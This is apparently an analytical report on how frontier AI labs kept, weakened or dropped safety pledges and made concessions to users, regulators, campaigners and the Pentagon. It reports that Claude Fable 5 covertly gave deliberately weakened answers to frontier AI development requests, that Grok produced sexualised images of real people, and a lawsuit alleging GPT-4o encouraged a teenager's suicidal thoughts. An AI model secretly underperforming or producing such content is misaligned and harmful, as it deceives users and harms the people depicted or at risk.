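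This is a strict standard, and nobody at Seoul promised to meet it. Even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. But the signatories did promise to say when a risk would become intolerable, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when they wrote about major steps like pausing development.

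At Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't make it safe enough. By METR's count, nine of the ten original signatories with frameworks had included conditions for halting deployment, but only six had included conditions for halting development, which is usually more expensive.

The Future of Life Institute found that four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's change in February 2026 was therefore part of a wider retreat. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

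Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to be careful with the reviewers' grades. Their views matter less for the pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

Companies have also retreated from commitments other than pauses. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened or removed it 75% of the time.

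Readers often couldn't learn what had changed from the company's own account of the revision. Zhu's strict test required the account to make clear which commitment, or at least which class of commitments, had changed and in which direction. By that test, 64% of the significant changes went unannounced, compared with 30% by a more lenient test that also accepted a mention without the direction. Companies failed the strict test more often for changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than for those that strengthened one (52%).

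These figures have limitations. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed only part of it individually, and no second person coded the changes independently. The 75% covers only existing commitments, so it leaves out any new promises a company added while weakening old ones. Every change counts equally, whether it removes a promise to pause or shortens a list of tests.

Companies also differ in how openly they revise their policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2 of its policy, so anyone could see how it had weakened its promise to pause. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

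### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The scores for the White House commitments stop at the end of 2024. Three months later, Google released a leading model without the safety information it had promised.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as its most capable yet but published no model card, the document in which a company describes how it built and tested a model. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, compiled a timeline of what followed in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. According to the timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken its promises to the White House and at Seoul.

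Google published a six-page card on 16 April. It didn't mention outside testers until it updated the card on 28 April, and it still didn't name them. A longer report appeared in late June. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's largest protest.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and to say when the tests took place.

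Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Its spokesperson told TIME that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Testing a model after release can't influence the decision to release it, though it may help with later versions.

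Whether Google broke its promises depends on the commitment. At Seoul it agreed to assess a model's risks before deployment, and it says it did. It agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The White House commitments called for a report on each significant new model but set no deadline. PauseAI's best argument concerns the promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Google could have met it even by saying that no government had tested the model before release, but it didn't answer when Fortune asked in April about the institute's role.

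The "experimental" label is a poor defence, because a publicly available model can do the same harm under any label. Google seems to have followed much of the promise's wording while defeating its purpose, which was to let outsiders see the evidence when a model came out.

A six-page model card takes little work to write, but delaying a release until the card is ready can put a lab at a disadvantage if a rival might release something better in the meantime. Google published its card three weeks after the model, so keeping the promise might have delayed the release by about three weeks.

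Other labs were also publishing less at the time. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model, since some of the company's other models did better on many benchmarks. The White House text partly supports OpenAI's position, because it covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. But it didn't specify whether that meant the frontier in July 2023, which GPT-4.1 had passed, or the frontier on the day of release.

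### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google's promise about weapons predates the others. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas.

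The pledge may have cost Google some business. In October 2018 the company decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

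Google gave competition as a reason for withdrawing a concession, which is close to what sceptics would predict. It described competition between countries, but it also had commercial rivals. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that kept its ban would have left the military market to the others.

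Google kept the pledge for more than six years before dropping it. Staff had won it by making Google choose between keeping a contract and keeping some of its engineers. Their only means of enforcing it afterwards was to protest again, and Google could withdraw it by editing a web page.

### Cost, attention and penalties

Labs tended to drop the promises that would have most limited what they could build or sell. Labs have retreated from promises to pause development even if competitors don't, and Google has given up its ban on weapons work. In both cases, companies mentioned competition when they changed their policies.

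But companies also neglected promises that would hardly have affected their competitive position, such as rewarding people who report flaws, providing a working email address and publishing a framework. These failures suggest that whether companies keep a promise depends on public attention as well as competition. All five of the best-known frontier labs published a framework, and most of the companies that didn't received little public attention. Google published its model card a week after Fortune's article, but it may have planned to publish then anyway, since it launched a new preview version of the model on the same day.

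The labs kept some demanding promises. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards that its policy required, and OpenAI's framework seems to have contributed to its decision to pause some training in the summer of 2026. Both companies could keep these promises and remain among the leading labs, which fits the claim that labs concede only what doesn't weaken their competitive position.

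No regulator is known to have fined or sued a company over any of the broken promises described here. The Federal Trade Commission has not publicly used the White House commitments in the way Brandie Nonnecke hoped. The main consequence for the companies was bad publicity. Publicity has some influence, since five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index completed its survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had once been little to no interest in taking part. But Anthropic ranked first in that index after weakening its most important pledge.

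Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Since companies can still revise their frameworks, the law gives them a reason to rewrite a promise before they break it. Anthropic and Google both gave up their most demanding promises by revising the text.

Zhu wants the law to require a list of every change as well as a justification. Such a list would make it much harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed, but a company willing to take the criticism could still weaken it openly.

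## What the other concessions cost: users, children, data centres and military contracts

A promise to pause development costs a lab nothing until one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Changes to a product, a building project or a military contract take effect sooner, so their cost is easier to estimate. Sceptics would expect that cost to be small, or to fall on rivals as well. Labs seldom publish the figures, so most of the estimates rest on simple arithmetic.

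### GPT-4o returns for six months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users missed GPT-4o, which had a warmer conversational style. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints quickly filled the thread when Altman took questions about GPT-5 on Reddit. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

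Bringing back GPT-4o mainly took computing capacity. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but couldn't offer them because it lacked the capacity. The chips that ran GPT-4o could have run a newer model. But the extra expense was probably small, because the people who went back to GPT-4o would otherwise have used GPT-5, which also needs chips, and OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o to software developers.

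OpenAI also had revenue to protect. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so every 100,000 subscribers who stayed were worth $24 million a year. The company was less accommodating when an old model was expensive to run. VentureBeat reported that it offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because of the cost of the chips.

Altman had promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that later models had adopted more of GPT-4o's warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the demand, because most people use ChatGPT free and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some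 of those who still relied on the model tried to build their own.

This kind of attachment was also a reason not to bring the model back. Altman said "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users objected to a restriction that Anthropic had disclosed only in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. When Claude Fable 5 detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours of the model's release on 9 June.

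Some critics objected to the deception. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Others thought Anthropic was protecting itself from competition. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He thought the restriction would give Anthropic more power over the frontier without slowing it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

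Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about a day. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly without blocking much harmless work, but it now called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff".

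Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Fable 5 would pass flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic defended the restriction by citing national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to create competing AI systems. Willison welcomed the openness but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

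Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Making them visible required more engineering work and caused more false alarms. It also let affected customers see when to take their work to a competitor. Concealment had probably benefited Anthropic, since a rival that doesn't know it is getting poor answers may waste weeks on them. But Anthropic gave up only the concealment and still refused to help competitors, much as sceptics would predict.

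Anthropic's June reversal left in place a safety measure that cost it business. To run Fable 5's new misuse filters, the company stores what users type and what the model produces for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted the model internally because of this storage.

### Parental controls and age checks

The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT and children also involved GPT-4o. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with the model. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, about two weeks after the company restored GPT-4o. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and audits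 by an independent monitor.

OpenAI promised parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September. By then, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were still deciding whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring, had also written to the company about children's safety. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies, and Adam's father had testified to the Senate. It is impossible to say which of these pressures mattered most, but the lawsuit clearly came before the promise.

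The controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up. A teenager can undo the link, but the parent then gets a notice. OpenAI did not include the automatic cut-off or the independent monitor that the Raines wanted.

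In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate from people's behaviour whether they were under 18, and to apply stricter settings if so. This reaches teenagers even if their parents do nothing. It also has a commercial purpose, because a company that can identify children can sell adults things it would not want children to have. OpenAI wrote that month that it had introduced age prediction in most markets to support its work on a version of ChatGPT for adults that gives users more freedom.

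OpenAI has published no figure for what these measures cost. Teenagers on free accounts bring in little money, so OpenAI would lose hardly any revenue if they used its chatbot less, though it might lose some future customers. Mistaking adults for children could cost more. If the system wrongly classed 1% of 700 million users as children, 7 million adults would face restrictions or have to prove their age, and some would presumably try another chatbot.

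Character.AI, a smaller company whose users chat with invented characters, gave up more than OpenAI, which kept its teenage users but changed the terms on which they could use ChatGPT. In November 2025, after similar lawsuits, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, its main product.

The concession did not end the legal pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the states win, penalties or court orders could cost OpenAI far more than the controls have.

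### Grok and images of real people

xAI came under pressure over something most of its competitors already refused to do. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

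On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Many critics saw this as charging for abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers.

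Part of this was compliance with the law rather than a concession, because sexual images of children are illegal, and many countries also ban such images of adults who haven't consented. But the new rule on editing applied everywhere, including places where a picture of an adult in a bikini might be lawful. To that extent, xAI made a concession that the law had not clearly required.

The change was also incomplete. Soon after the announcement, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. X had announced a restriction on what Grok's account would do in public, but the reporters could still get such images in private.

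No one has published an estimate of the revenue xAI lost. Some people may have subscribed for the images, particularly in the five days when only subscribers could make them through Grok's public account. Investors seem not to have been deterred, since xAI announced $20 billion of new funding on 6 January, during the scandal. Giving up the feature removed something that set Grok apart, but it brought xAI closer to its rivals' rules and gave no competitor a freedom that xAI lacked.

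### OpenAI's promises to the places where it builds

Concessions on data centres might be expected to hurt labs most, because computing capacity limits what a lab can train and sell. OpenAI published its National Community Compact on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* promised host communities a clear say in data centre projects.

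*OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had been working on the pledges before the vote. The record supports this, at least on energy. In January 2026, OpenAI had already promised in *Stargate Community* to pay its own way on energy across Stargate, its American data-centre programme. In March it signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the pledge as an agreement to build, bring or buy new power and cover the cost of delivering it. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the pledge contained no specific new policies and that much would depend on state and local regulators.

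The election therefore can't have caused the energy promise, but local opposition to data centres may have, since it was growing well before November. Other parts of the pledge went further than the January text. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) lists independent noise studies, publication of each site's water and electricity use, and financial guarantees to protect other electricity customers if OpenAI delays or cancels a project. OpenAI also promised to make a separate agreement for each campus and to discuss it with residents while the plans could still change.

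Data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project only after the important decisions have been made. OpenAI responded to this grievance by promising to stop, but *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports exceptions for security, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last exception could be broad, since a company might regard the size of a planned site, or even its own name, as sensitive while it is still buying land.

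The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, which leaves out much of what it uses. By January 2026 OpenAI had planned more than half of the 10 gigawatts it wanted by 2029, and partners were developing many of the sites:

- Oracle and Vantage in Port Washington, Wisconsin;
- Oracle and Related Digital in Saline Township, Michigan;
- Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin;
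- SB Energy in Milam County, Texas.

People living near those sites still have the January promise on energy, but not the compact's guarantees or its limits on secrecy. OpenAI can make separate arrangements, and it had promised residents their own compact in Ohio, where SB Energy is developing a campus. It also proposed laws that would protect residents no matter who builds nearby.

OpenAI offered neither the pause nor the ban that many voters had asked for. It plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia. The state's incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for pausing data-centre development, Gil reported.

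By a rough calculation, the promises cost little compared with the buildings. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a $500 billion programme for 10 gigawatts, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would have had to pay for its own electricity anyway, at about $525 million a year for one gigawatt running constantly (8.76 million megawatt-hours at an assumed $60 each). It conceded only the costs that might otherwise have fallen on other customers, such as new power lines and substations. If those came to $1 billion for a one-gigawatt site, they would add 2% to the cost of building it.

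The other promises cost even less. In Effingham County, OpenAI agreed that the utility could cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. If the cuts totalled 50 hours a year, they would cover 0.6% of the time. OpenAI also gave $4.8 million, about a ten-thousandth of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, for free school meals for the county's 14,000 students.

Competitors are taking on similar costs. Anthropic had promised in February to cover increases in electricity prices, and on the day of the compact Google pledged to pay the full electricity costs of a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming. OpenAI's proposals would make some of its promises compulsory for everyone and give easier grid connections to campuses that can reduce their consumption. OpenAI had already agreed to such reductions in Georgia, so a law like this might help it.

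### Two answers to the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later wanted the right to use their models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei refused the day before the deadline. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this designation for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary into its systems. It became formal in early March and also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies, because military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

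OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the evening of 27 February. Users and staff objected, some customers joined a boycott, and on 2 March Altman said the company would amend the terms. He admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The added language barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. This was an improvement because agencies can often buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. However, the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data by accident, and outsiders have not seen the full contract.

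The amendment cost OpenAI no known revenue. The Pentagon accepted it within days, which suggests that it did not rule out anything the Pentagon urgently wanted to do. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March, but she did so because OpenAI had signed the deal, not because it amended it. The amendment probably helped OpenAI keep other staff.

Anthropic's refusal was far more expensive. The company sued on 9 March, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to make the harm sound large because it was seeking an emergency order. Even so, the $200 million contract alone was worth more than anything else a lab is known to have given up in these cases. OpenAI took over similar work at once.

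The courts gave Anthropic only partial relief. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Hegseth had also relied on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer financially, but thought the military's interest in choosing its suppliers during a conflict outweighed that harm.

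Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend as people left ChatGPT, and the company's record public offering in November shows that the dispute did not scare off investors. The refusal was still risky, because Anthropic could not have counted on these gains in February, when it faced losing a major customer and possibly many others.

The refusal was not a concession, but it shows that a lab will sometimes accept a serious disadvantage for a principle, even when a rival is ready to take its place. Google had abandoned its own weapons pledge a year earlier under much less pressure. Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that campaigners could get the same sacrifice from the company by asking for it, because it already believed in these two limits, and they affected a small part of its business until the government retaliated.

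### Which cases put a lab at a disadvantage

The table lists the concessions from most to least expensive. The order in the middle is uncertain because no company has published what its changes cost.

| Case | What the lab gave up | Likely cost | Burden compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (resistance, not a concession) | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other sales | Hundreds of millions of dollars; Anthropic warned of billions | Much heavier; OpenAI took similar work |
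| OpenAI's data-centre compact | Grid costs, guarantees, local spending and some secrecy | Perhaps 2% of construction costs at the sites covered | Similar on energy; somewhat heavier on disclosure |
| OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction | Some use by teenagers and by adults classed as children | Unknown; probably modest | Heavier if rivals check ages less strictly |
| xAI's limits on Grok | A feature that attracted some users | Unknown; some subscriptions | Little; most rivals already had such limits |
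| OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Computing capacity for six months | Small, and offset by subscriptions it kept | Slight |
| OpenAI amends its Pentagon terms | Some possible surveillance work | No known loss of revenue | Lighter than Anthropic's |
| Anthropic reveals Fable 5's limits | Concealment affecting 0.03% of traffic | Very small | Slight; it still refuses to help competitors |

Only Anthropic's refusal clearly burdened one lab much more than its rivals. Among the actual concessions, age prediction comes closest to doing so, because an adult who is asked to prove their age can open another chatbot in seconds. This comparison leaves out OpenAI's postponed share offering, whose cost is unknown.

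The data-centre compact could put OpenAI at more of a disadvantage if it starts to own more of its sites while rivals keep renting from developers who have made no such commitments. OpenAI could avoid much of that burden by continuing to rely on partners.

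## What was demanded and refused, and which kinds of pressure worked

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Most of the people whom labs have turned down had no such power, but they also tended to ask for more than the people who succeeded. It is therefore hard to tell whether labs refused because the demands were too burdensome or because nobody could penalise them for refusing. If the burden is the obstacle, campaigners should ask for less, or for rules that cover every lab, but if they lack power, they need a way to penalise labs that refuse.

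### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if labs didn't agree quickly. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that labs could have continued most of their research and kept selling existing products, so the demand was narrower than many critics assumed. More than 30,000 people signed, but no lab paused.

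Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a reason for not pausing AI development that labs have repeated ever since. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an interviewer asked him why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai replied. He thought a pause could work only if governments were involved. Google was then building Gemini to catch up with GPT-4, and a six-month pause would have delayed that.

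OpenAI had less to lose from a pause. Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that in May he told the Senate OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. The pause would have ended in September, so OpenAI could apparently have promised it without changing its plans. Altman instead complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

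Even an easy promise would have required OpenAI to let outsiders check that it kept its word, give up the freedom to change its mind if Google pulled ahead, and explain why it wouldn't agree to a second pause. Altman also objected, fairly, that the letter ignored safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. But OpenAI would have given up much less than Google, and the two companies gave the same answer.

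On 30 May Altman did sign a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement was 22 words long (Fortune, 2023) and did not commit its signatories to any action.

### Warnings, hunger strikes and a proposed ban

The current and former employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 made four demands. They wanted companies to:

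- stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism of AI risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms less than two weeks earlier. It already had an anonymous hotline and later published its policy on raising concerns. No frontier lab has publicly accepted the demand about confidential information, which would let an employee decide when rivals could read a company's secrets. The same people made all four demands with equally limited leverage, so the different results suggest that how much the companies would have to give up mattered. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats were still asking OpenAI for something similar.

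In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. His strike lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, Trazzi for about a week and Sheremet for about two. Neither company announced any change in response.

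Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs agreed to stop too. This was a modest demand, because DeepMind wouldn't have had to stop unless every major rival agreed. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. He evidently didn't object much to the idea itself. He may have been unwilling to reward a hunger strike, since a company that does so can expect more of them.

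The next petition, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The leading labs carried on. Several of them openly aim to build superintelligence, and the signatories had no means of stopping them. Under either explanation, a petition that asked labs to give up so much, from people with so little power over them, was bound to fail, so the refusal is little evidence for which explanation is right.

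Anthropic's critics chose a more promising moment on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety released a statement that day saying Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Over 1,000 people signed within a week.

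Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, when they could have penalised the company by staying away. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement, but it did not restore the promise to pause, whose removal the critics had complained about.

### How companies usually answer a boycott

Companies in other industries refuse most campaigners too. Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University, published an influential study of corporate boycotts in 2008. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) summarises its findings. Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and that attention had a stronger effect on a company whose reputation had recently declined.

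Citing his 2008 study and earlier research, he estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), his 2011 study covered 133 boycotts against 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, all of which had attracted the attention of five national newspapers, and about 25% of the boycotts produced a concession.

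The true rate is probably lower, because the data leave out campaigns that no national newspaper covered. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) suggested that data on every boycott would show that most failed. The rate also mixes large demands with small ones. One of the successes King counted is a 2001 boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and planned to spend 35% more with minority businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement is much easier for a company than stopping work on its main product.

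Even well-publicised boycotts fail about three times in four, so a lab's decision to ignore one doesn't need an explanation specific to AI companies.

King also found that investors often react even if customers don't. A targeted company's share price fell by an average of half a percent when campaigners announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026, so for most of this period critics could not put pressure on either company by lowering its share price. Anthropic's critics can now also buy shares and file resolutions. Kellogg Insight reports that, in King's research, shareholder activism affected a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts did, because analysts assume that shareholders know the company from the inside.

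Publicity doesn't always produce the change campaigners want. McDonnell and King found that companies increased their announcements about their good works more when a boycott got more coverage. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King has since suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" now that so many campaigns compete for attention.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

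The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 met both of King's conditions, since it attracted wide coverage and OpenAI's reputation was already suffering. It began as a protest against OpenAI's government contracts and its leaders' political donations, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The organisers accused OpenAI of agreeing to "any lawful purpose", which they took to include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Euronews, 2026).

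Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that QuitGPT counted about 2.5 million people who had pledged to leave ChatGPT. The count doesn't show how much revenue OpenAI lost, because most people use ChatGPT for free and some who pledged may not have left. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, three times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. If one in twenty had, the loss would have been $30 million a year.

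OpenAI partly gave way. Altman announced the amended contract on 2 March, the day before demonstrators gathered outside the company's headquarters, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The demonstration therefore could not have caused the amendment, but the cancellations and the anger among staff came early enough to have done so. OpenAI kept the contract and added language on surveillance, but made no comparable change on weapons.

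ChatGPT subscribers had unusual power in this dispute because they could switch to Claude, whose maker had just refused the same customer. They have much less power over the speed of AI development, because the companies that make the best alternatives to ChatGPT are racing too.

### Three state laws

If labs refuse demands mainly because they fear falling behind, they should be more willing to accept a law that also binds their rivals. Some labs were, but others fought such a law, so labs do not uniformly oppose regulation.

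California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the strictest of three prominent state bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. It applied to companies offering such models in California, wherever they were based.

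OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of a provision that would let the state sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. After state senator Scott Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not change their positions. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

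The labs were friendlier to SB 53, which makes companies publish and follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't stop them from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI didn't endorse it and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

New York's RAISE Act shows the same preference. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version she signed in December.

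Support from the labs therefore grew as the bills lost the power to stop a release. This weakens the view that only competition keeps labs from accepting limits, because SB 1047 would have limited their American rivals too. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a federal law. But a company that says it can't slow down alone, and then opposes a rule that would let the state slow everyone, has to show that it wants some other binding rule.

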